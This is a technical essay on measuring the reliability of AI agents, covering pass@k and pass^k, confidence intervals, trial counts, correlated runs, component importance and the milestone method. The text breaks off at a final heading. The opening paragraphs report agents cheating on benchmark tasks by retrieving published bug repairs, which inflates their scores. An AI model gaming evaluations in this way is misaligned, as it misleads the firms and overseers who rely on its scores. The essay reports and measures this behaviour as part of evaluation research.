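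Testers can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and the choice can change the score greatly. In Cursor's analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% with the retrieved repairs counted as successes. If they counted as failures, the score would be about 32%. If those runs were left out, it would be about 71%, assuming that the model retrieved nothing in the runs it failed. Testers first have to find the cheating. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each task by the time a skilled human needs and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Its staff search the runs for cheating with language models, keywords and their own reading, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

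If an agent cheats on some test tasks, a firm that wants to predict how it will do at work should block the shortcut and run those tasks again. If the firm can't do that, it should normally count the cheating as failure, even though the agent may be able to do some of the tasks without cheating. An agent that looks up the published repair for an old bug hasn't shown that it can repair a new one, for which no repair exists yet. Leaving the runs out makes the success rate too high if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining tasks are easier than the population they were drawn from. Looking up old cases isn't cheating if the firm's staff may do it too, and the agent should then have the same access in the test.

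### Human results on the same tasks

A human success rate provides a comparison for the agent's score and can expose faulty items. When competent people repeatedly fail an item that seems easy, an error in the answer key is a likely cause. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically get more than 90% of GAIA items right. An agent that scores 90% on GAIA is therefore at about the human level, and one that scores 99.9% would be far above it.

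A fair comparison requires giving humans and agents the same materials, and METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents. The testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. A company's own engineer, who already knows the code, would probably be faster. METR's times are therefore more useful for judging whether an agent can replace a newcomer than whether it can replace a colleague who knows the code.

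Label noise affects people and agents alike, but it cancels out only in some comparisons. Suppose that people succeed 98% of the time and the agent 90%, and that the grader rejects a tenth of all correct work. The measured success rates are then 88.2% and 81%. Their ratio is still 0.92, the same as with a perfect grader. But the agent's measured failure rate is only 1.6 times the human one, while its true failure rate is five times as high. Anyone who compares nines or failure rates can therefore badly underestimate how far the agent is behind people.

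### Several attempts at each task

One run per task gives an average success rate but cannot show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. Two measures of repeated success have become common. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

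$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

and a benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks.

Nobody knows *p*, so the tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c* and estimates

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominators count the ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. The numerator for pass^k, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also use, counts the choices that contain only successes, and the one for pass@k counts those that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. Of the ten ways to choose three runs, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. None contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

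Cubing the observed success rate instead would give 51% for pass^3, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The same bias appears with pass^2. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs it succeeds twice a quarter of the time and once half of the time, so the squared success rate averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 37.5%. The estimator above gives 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise, which averages the correct 25%. However, *k* can't exceed the number of runs, so five runs per task aren't enough to estimate pass^8 directly.

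### Variation within and between tasks

Two agents can both average a 90% success rate in different ways. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, while Agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 (average success rate) | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 90% | 81% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
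| pass@8 | 90% | 99.999999% |

Every other agent with a 90% average falls between these two, because pass^k can never be higher than the average success rate *s* or lower than *s*ᵏ. The variance of a single outcome splits in the same way:

$$s(1-s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within tasks}}$$

Both agents have a total variance of 0.09. Agent A's variance is all between tasks, because it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. Agent B's is all within tasks, because it may succeed or fail on any attempt at any task.

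Real agents show a mixture of consistent and varying results across tasks. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of its tasks. Among those that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. With an average near 50%, variation within tasks can account for at most about a third of the total variance. Six runs can mislead about any single task, though, because a task with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of producing six successes in a row.

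Two studies from 2026 found similar mixtures elsewhere:

| Agents and tasks | Runs per task | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, software tasks near its limit (METR) | 6 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, desktop tasks (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| 13 agents, industrial analyses (Peng and colleagues) | 3 | 23% to 37% | 10% to 29% |

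In ten attempts at each desktop task, GPT-5 never succeeded on about 22% of the tasks, always succeeded on 36% and had mixed results on the other 42%. For the same agent, one company could therefore report 78% by counting tasks solved at least once, while another could report 36% by counting only tasks solved every time. Peng and colleagues tested 13 agents, including very recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Eighteen tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis, and 11 of the 13 agents failed each of these at least once in three attempts. Another attempt would have helped these agents little, because they mostly repeated the same errors.

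Pass^k describes repetitions of the same task. A refund desk usually gets different requests, and if these are drawn at random from the population of requests, Agent A and Agent B each have a 43% chance of handling eight in a row correctly. Pass^k is the right measure when the same job recurs, such as a report the agent compiles every night. When requests differ, repeated runs are useful because they show whether failures fall on particular tasks, as Agent A's do. The firm can then give those tasks to a person.

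The tester also has to decide what should stay the same between runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. All three models were still less likely to succeed on all three attempts than on a single one. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. Identical runs therefore measure only one source of variation. If screens, wording and server load will vary in use, the firm should let them vary in the test too.

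### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made one of the broadest attempts to measure these differences. The final version of their study, for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. The team ran each model five times on 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known errors. They also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from the Princeton dashboard.

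| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | how much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and rephrased requests | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | 0.43 to 0.84 |
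| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that this score has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has risen steadily. They found moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

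How large the gap looks depends partly on the scale. The agent with the lowest reliability score on the dashboard scores 0.69 and succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, while the agent with the highest scores 0.87 and succeeds on 74.6%. Accuracy differs by 58 percentage points and reliability by 0.18, but an agent that fails five times out of six already scores 0.69, which leaves little room for the score to rise. The better agent fails 70% less often, and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect. This comparison is between agents, not over time, but it suggests that a small rise in the score may represent a larger improvement than it appears to.

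The individual metrics are more informative than the average. Most agents handle broken tools well, but their accuracy can drop when someone rephrases the request. Scores for handling rephrased requests range from 0.76 to 0.96. The most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time but scores only 0.54 on whether its confidence separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance. Its confidence therefore gives users little help in finding the fifth of its answers that are wrong.

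*Outcome consistency* needs the most careful reading. For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, the formula is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2 = 1-4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task on which every run has the same outcome scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1 and Agent B, with enough runs, 0.64. But an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs and ignores whether they succeeded. On the dashboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth-highest of the 15. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest, 0.55. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only next to the success rate. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, since an agent that always fails gets zero.

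The score also tends to be somewhat too high when there are few runs. On a task with an even chance of success, five runs cannot split evenly, and the score averages 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula made some scores too low by giving zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Several readers pointed out the mistake, and the corrected formula gives four in five a score of 0.36.

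### Whether high accuracy makes consistency irrelevant

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that 99% accuracy does not make separate reliability metrics redundant for high-stakes work without supervision. They think an agent doing such work needs three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) before the nature of its failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They are answering a possible objection to their own work. An agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so the metrics might become redundant as accuracy rises, and people could perhaps live with a 1% failure rate even if the failures were completely unpredictable.

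For outcome consistency, the objection already holds at success rates well below 99.9%. Variation within tasks can't exceed the total variance, so an agent with success rate *s* scores at least (2*s* − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% success, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. Two agents with 99% success rates can therefore differ only slightly on this metric, even if one fails only on gift cards and the other fails at random.

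The difference between those two agents can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a failure costs 100 times what a success earns. At 99% accuracy, the agent that fails at random loses an average of 0.01 per request, as in the table of failure costs above. If the other agent's failures all fall on an identifiable 1% of requests, the firm can pass those to a clerk and earn 0.99 from the rest, averaged over all requests. Knowing where the failures are adds (1 − *s*)*c* per request, where *c* is the cost of a failure. This benefit shrinks to 0.01 at three nines if a failure costs 10, and at five nines if it costs 1,000. The researchers' range of three to five nines is therefore reasonable for failures that cost 10 to 1,000 times what a success earns. If failures cost less, consistency stops mattering at a lower accuracy.

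## How many trials a claim of high reliability needs

Suppose the firm tests its refund agent on 1,000 different requests and all of them succeed. An agent that fails on an average of two requests in 1,000 would have a 13.5% chance of completing the same test without a failure, so the result doesn't establish that the firm's agent meets a 99.9% target. The number of trials needed to establish that depends on how many failures occur and on whether the trials are independent draws from the requests the agent will receive in actual use.

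### Tests without a failure

If the agent's failure rate is *q*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this probability is 5%, because any worse agent would have produced a clean result less often than that:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the firm can claim a failure rate of at most 0.3%, or a success rate of at least 99.7%. In general, *n* clean trials are enough to claim about log₁₀(*n*/3) nines, so each additional nine takes ten times as many trials.

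The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the agent is good enough. If 100 suppliers each submit an agent that succeeds 98.9% of the time, about four of the agents will complete 299 trials without a failure, even though none meets the 99% target.

If failures occur, the firm needs more trials to support the same claim. The upper limit on the failure rate is then the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

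| Failures seen | Trials for 99% | Trials for 99.9% | Trials for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | about 77,500 |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of passing a 299-trial test for 99% reliability that allows no failures. It has a 92% chance of passing a 473-trial test that allows one. The firm must choose between these tests in advance. If it plans for 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only when it sees one failure, an agent at exactly 99% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

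### Error bars near 100%

Most published error bars for language models rely on the normal approximation, which treats the observed success rate ŝ as if it were normally distributed around the true one:

$$\hat s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of interval for tests with many questions. Its width depends on the observed success rate and is zero when every trial succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared it with three alternatives. The *Clopper-Pearson* or exact interval applies the reasoning of the zero-failure bound to both ends, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each. The *Wilson* interval is an approximation that works better near 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with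 the results.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 99 successes in 100 | 100 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 97.0% to 101.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 94.6% to 99.97% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Wilson | 94.6% to 99.8% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.6% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over agents of every ability, and the intervals contain the true accuracy much less often for highly reliable agents. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains this agent's true rate only about 63% of the time.

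The number of failures is a better guide than the number of trials to whether a normal approximation is safe. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, uses the approximation only when the expected number of failures exceeds 30. At 99.9% reliability, that requires more than 30,000 trials.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. I expect most testers will be happy with that advice for ordinary benchmarks, but a firm that has to guarantee a minimum success rate near 100% has reason to use the exact limit. With a one-sided 95% Wilson limit, it could claim 99% reliability after 268 trials without a failure. But an agent that is exactly 99% reliable would pass all 268 trials 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% limit should allow.

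### Repeated runs and similar tasks

All these calculations assume independent trials. Five runs of one refund request aren't independent evidence about refund requests in general, because whatever makes that request easy or hard is the same each time. The loss depends on the *within-task correlation* ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the average success rate is as precise as it would be with

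$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 200 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 3.4, so 1,000 runs are worth about 294 independent ones. Ten runs per task would raise this to about 313, and no number of repeats could raise it above 333. A single run on each of 1,000 different tasks would be worth the full 1,000.

A correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They ran most models 64 times on each of 50 FRAMES questions. At a correlation of 0.6, those 3,200 runs per model give about as much information as 82 independent ones. They recommend more tasks over more repeats for a fixed budget,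 but they also give a simpler error formula that divides by the total number of runs. That formula would make the error bars for the FRAMES runs about six times too narrow. Miller warns against pooling runs in this way.

Repeating tasks adds almost no information when an agent is very consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld desktop tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. The correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.93, so the 250 runs provide about as much information as 53 independent runs. Setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results doesn't help either. In Miller's example with true/false questions, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

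Different tasks can be correlated too. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, so the test provided only about as much evidence as a ninth as many independent questions would. A firm that writes 30 variants of each of ten refund requests has the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates confidence intervals from a table of per-item results.

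If all 1,000 runs succeed, the firm can't estimate the correlation between runs of the same task. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% if the runs are independent and 1.5% if each task always has the same outcome. A cautious firm should therefore count its 200 different tasks as the trials and claim 98.5% reliability. Repeats of a task count as fresh trials only if the firm wants to know about that particular task, such as a nightly report.

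The same arithmetic limits claims about long tasks. A main author of METR's time-horizon study estimates that measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, and label noise far below 1%. The original study had about 170 tasks in total. Diversity matters because a narrow set of tasks may leave out the kind the agent fails at in real use. The figure of 300 is a minimum, because an agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail three of those tasks on average, and three failures in 300 give an exact interval of about 97.1% to 99.8% for the success rate.

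### How far testing can go

Running enough trials to show two or three nines is practical for most office work, but engineers have known for decades that it is impractical for the highest reliability levels in aviation and plant safety. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. These figures assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant and that the test stops at the first failure, which makes the test as short as possible but statistically weak.

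Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for a very large number of trials. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which six stages of repair cut a program's failure rate from 98% per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

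*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the limits of what one can establish about software that needs ultra-high dependability. A Bayesian calculation illustrates the difficulty. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, then after *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next *m* all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A thousand successes therefore give only about an even chance of another thousand. Being 95% sure of another thousand would require about 19,000 successes without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

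IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, though it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. For a function that a plant needs only occasionally, level 4 requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, which 30,000 demands without a failure would show. For a function in continuous use, it requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure to show.

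Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to support different claims about their death rate with 95% confidence, and how long that would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Claim about the cars' death rate | Miles | Time |
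|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | about 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | about 500 years |

Testing the second and third claims takes so many miles because it requires observing failures. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and the comparison with human drivers takes about 99. The same number of failures is enough when failures are more common. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.8% wrong, the firm needs about 12,400 requests to show that the agent is better, with the same confidence and chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, which makes their figures optimistic. Their method also assumes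 that neither the system nor its use changes during the test. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out this assumption and accepts their conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

An AI agent is easier to test than a car in one respect, because a firm can run thousands of copies at once. The bottleneck is then the supply of different tasks and correct grades. If grading costs $5 per request, demonstrating 99.9% reliability without a failure in the test costs about $15,000, and demonstrating 99.999% costs about $1.5 million.

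### Using other evidence

One reply to these limits is to count what the firm knew before the test. Bayesian methods can do this, but the result may depend on details of the prior belief that nobody can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to self-driving cars, asks for less. An assessor might say only that he is 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. The method then picks the least favourable belief that fits this statement. If θ is his prior confidence, ε the low failure rate he has in mind and *q*ₘₐₓ the highest tolerable one, his confidence in the claim after *n* clean trials is at least

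$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-q_{\max})^n}$$

The second term in the denominator assigns all his remaining doubt to the possibility that the agent only just misses the target, because such an agent is the hardest to detect.

With a prior confidence of 90%, the assessor needs 830 clean trials to be 95% confident of three nines, instead of 2,995. With 80% he needs 1,731, and with 50% he needs 3,270, more than if he had ignored his prior knowledge. With 95% he needs no trials, so the basis for that prior should be examined. A single failure reduces his guaranteed confidence to zero unless he can also defend a minimum failure rate. This is because his prior allows for an agent that never fails, and in the worst case his entire 90% confidence was in such an agent, which the failure rules out.

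*Accelerated testing* aims to run the relevant trials faster than they would occur in use. Butler and Finelli show that this works for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their flight standard takes 1.3 years. They add that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

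*Rare-event testing* selects difficult cases and corrects for how rarely they occur. Suppose 1% of an agent's refund requests involve disputed card payments. If the agent handles 300 of these without a failure, its failure rate on disputed payments is at most 1%, and they contribute at most 0.01% to its overall failure rate. A random sample would need about 30,000 requests to support a limit that low. But the 0.01% limit applies to the agent as a whole only if it never fails on the other 99% of requests, which the test didn't examine. The limit also depends on knowing how common the difficult cases are. If they make up 3% of requests, it rises to 0.03%.

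For some parts of a system, a firm can replace trials with *formal proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The firm could prove that its payment program never refunds more than the customer paid and never refunds the same order twice, whatever instructions the language model sends it. It couldn't prove that the agent judges complaints correctly, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct judgement is. A proof also holds only if the specification is right and the hardware and other software behave as assumed. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, explain that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. The firm would therefore keep the payment rules in a small separate program, so that the proof covers the expensive errors and the tests can concentrate on the rest.

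### When the requests or the model change

A change in the mix of requests can make old trial results inaccurate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gets a tenth of gift card refunds wrong and everything else right. If gift card refunds rise from 1% of requests to 20% after Christmas, its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. The firm can recalculate the overall failure rate for a new mix only if it has separately tested enough requests of each kind.

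The count of successes has to restart with each new model version, because 2,995 successes by one program place no statistical limit on the failure rate of a different program. A small edit to the instructions can also change how an agent behaves. At 20 requests an hour, day and night, a firm needs six days of live use without a failure to support a claim of three nines, about two months for four nines, and 1.7 years for five nines. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the firm will never see enough use of one version to support a claim of five nines.

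Many teams rerun a fixed set of tasks after each update. Miller shows that running the old and new versions on the same tasks is an efficient way to compare them, because the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. But if the new version gets all 300 tasks in a set right, the firm has shown only 99% reliability for that version, regardless of how the old one did. To count the old version's results as further evidence, the firm needs an argument that the new version is probably no worse. That argument could serve as the prior statement in a conservative Bayesian calculation. The proof about the payment program still holds after the update, as long as the program and the conditions the proof assumes haven't changed.

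## Estimating a whole system's reliability from its parts

End-to-end tests are slow when each run takes hours, and they reveal little about an agent that almost never finishes. Many teams therefore test components separately and calculate the system's success rate from the results. The exact formula requires success rates that ordinary component tests don't measure.

### The chain rule

Suppose a task succeeds only if all *n* steps succeed, and let *Sᵢ* stand for the success of step *i*. Then

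$$P(\text{all succeed})=P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_n\mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the step's success rate among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. This *chain rule* holds whether or not the steps are independent. If they are independent and equally reliable, it reduces to the power formula *pⁿ*.

A component test usually measures how often a step succeeds on inputs that the tester prepared, which can differ greatly from how often it succeeds on the inputs it receives in the full system. Multiplying these rates to estimate the system's reliability also ignores any relation between failures at different steps, so the true rate can be far above or below the product. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps per run, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that real agents' errors at different steps are related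 (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*).

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimates the system's reliability when the same requests are hard at every step. Suppose 80% of refund requests are easy and every step succeeds on them, while each step has only a 50% chance on the other 20%. Each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time when tested alone, so the product is 35%. But the agent completes about 80% of requests, because it handles all the easy ones. Hard requests tend to fail early, so the later steps receive mostly easy ones.

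Multiplying the steps' success rates overestimates the system's reliability when steps do worse on the agent's own work than on the tester's clean inputs. The step that decides on a refund might be tested on a tidy order record, but in use it reads the agent's notes, which may be long and confusing even when correct. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time on clean inputs, the product is 90%, but the true rate is 75% if the last nine steps succeed only 97% of the time on the agent's notes.

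Testing a step on clean inputs is appropriate if correct work on the earlier steps always gives it the same input. Few office tasks are that predictable, but the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, is predictable when the solver follows a fixed strategy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses clean inputs to estimate success rates on this puzzle. Because the correct input to every step is known in advance, the test can run on a random sample of steps.

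A late step can also look unreliable because the agent rarely reaches it. If an agent reaches the payment step in 20 of 100 runs and pays correctly in 18 of them, the step's success rate is 90%, although only 18% of runs include a correct payment. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) reports that in tests of security agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information from earlier in a task, but it had mostly failed to reach the point where it needed the information.

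### Which component matters most

A system that needs all ten of its components has a success rate of zero if nine are perfect and one never works, even though the component scores average 90%. The refund agent that can do everything except issue the payment fails in this way. An average can also mislead when every component works some of the time. Three independent components with success rates of 99%, 99% and 70% average 89%, but a system that needs all three succeeds 69% of the time.

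| Change | Component success rates | System success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99%, 99%, 70% | 68.6% |
| Perfect one strong component | 100%, 99%, 70% | 69.3% |
| Raise the weak component to 99% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 97.0% |

Reliability engineers use *importance measures* to decide which component to work on. The best known is *Birnbaum importance*, which *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) defines as the system's success rate with the component working minus its success rate with the component failed. If *h* is the system's success rate and *pᵢ* the component's, this equals the rate at which one changes with the other:

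$$I_i=\frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i}=h(p_i=1)-h(p_i=0)$$

In a chain, a component's importance is the product of all the other components' success rates. Here it is 0.98 for the weak component and 0.69 for each strong one, so raising the weak component's success rate by one percentage point raises the system's by 0.98 points. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) also works through a chain of three components and finds that the least reliable one matters most.

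The two importances differ by a factor of only 1.4, while the improvements in the table differ by a factor of about 40. As *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) points out, a component's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own success rate, so it doesn't reflect how much the component can improve. Multiplying the importance by 1 − *pᵢ* gives the most the team could gain from improving a component, which is 29 percentage points for the weak one and 0.7 for a strong one. The team should compare these gains with the cost of the work.

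In the system with nine perfect components, the broken one has an importance of 1 and the others 0. Once the team repairs it, all ten have an importance of 1, because losing any one of them would stop the system. These importances add up to 10, so they can't be shares of the credit for a working system.

The formula assumes that parts fail independently. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) notes that the original definition of Birnbaum's measure for component lifetimes has the same restriction. When failures are related, a team can measure a step's effect on the whole task directly by having a person supply the correct output for that step and running the rest as usual. A system with backup components needs a different formula because it can survive the loss of a part.

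### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) wanted to know how often AI agents could complete dangerous tasks at which they almost always fail. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests two of the DeepMind team's methods.

The *milestone method* applies the chain rule. The tester divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, the tester starts the agent as if it had passed the earlier ones, for instance by giving it a human-written solution to them, and has it attempt the milestone many times. The share of successful attempts at each milestone estimates one factor of the chain rule, and the product of these shares estimates the success rate for the whole task.

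Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 20% of the time, so it completes the task 0.8% of the time. In 100 end-to-end runs, the agent has a 45% chance of never succeeding, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate is 0.89 percentage points, more than the rate itself. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard error is 0.28 points. The total work may be similar, because each attempt covers only part of the task. The milestone method is more precise because later milestones get as many attempts as the first one, whereas only about four in 100 end-to-end runs would reach the third.

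Højmark and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With *N* attempts per milestone, success rates *pᵢ* and a product of *p*, the variances relative to *p*² satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right)\le\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

The left side closely approximates the variance of the milestone estimate, and the right side is the variance of the estimate from *N* end-to-end runs. In the example, they are 12/*N* and 124/*N*.

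This advantage almost disappears for reliable agents. With ten milestones at 99.9% each, the two sides are 0.01001/*N* and 0.01006/*N*. Milestones also don't reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate reliability when no failures occur. To show with 95% confidence that a chain of ten components succeeds 99.9% of the time, a firm needs 2,995 trials of every component without a failure, the same as the number of end-to-end trials it would otherwise need. The numbers match because a chain with success rate *s* has probability *sⁿ* of producing no failures in *n* trials of each component, just as it does in *n* end-to-end trials. Milestones therefore help much more with estimating a rare success than a rare failure.

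### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the product is zero, which is probably too low. In that case, Phuong and colleagues use *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model writes *N* possible continuations, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to advance the task, and the agent continues from there.

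The tester then converts the amount of help into a probability. Choosing item *i* on the list costs log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of information, so the estimate for a run with choices *i*₁ to *iₖ* is

$$P\approx\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

Each choice of the top item multiplies the estimate by 1/2, each choice of the second by 1/6, and each of the third by 1/12. These weights add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they form a valid probability distribution, but they need not match how often the agent would act that way without help.

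An expert who always approves the model's top suggestion therefore still halves the estimate at every step. Ten trivial steps at the end of a task would divide the estimate by 1,024, even if the agent never failed one. Højmark and colleagues use this to argue that no formula can convert bits of expert help into success rates. Adding enough trivial steps to an easy task would give it the same number of bits as a hard task, although the agent often completes the easy task and rarely completes the hard one.

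### Testing the two methods

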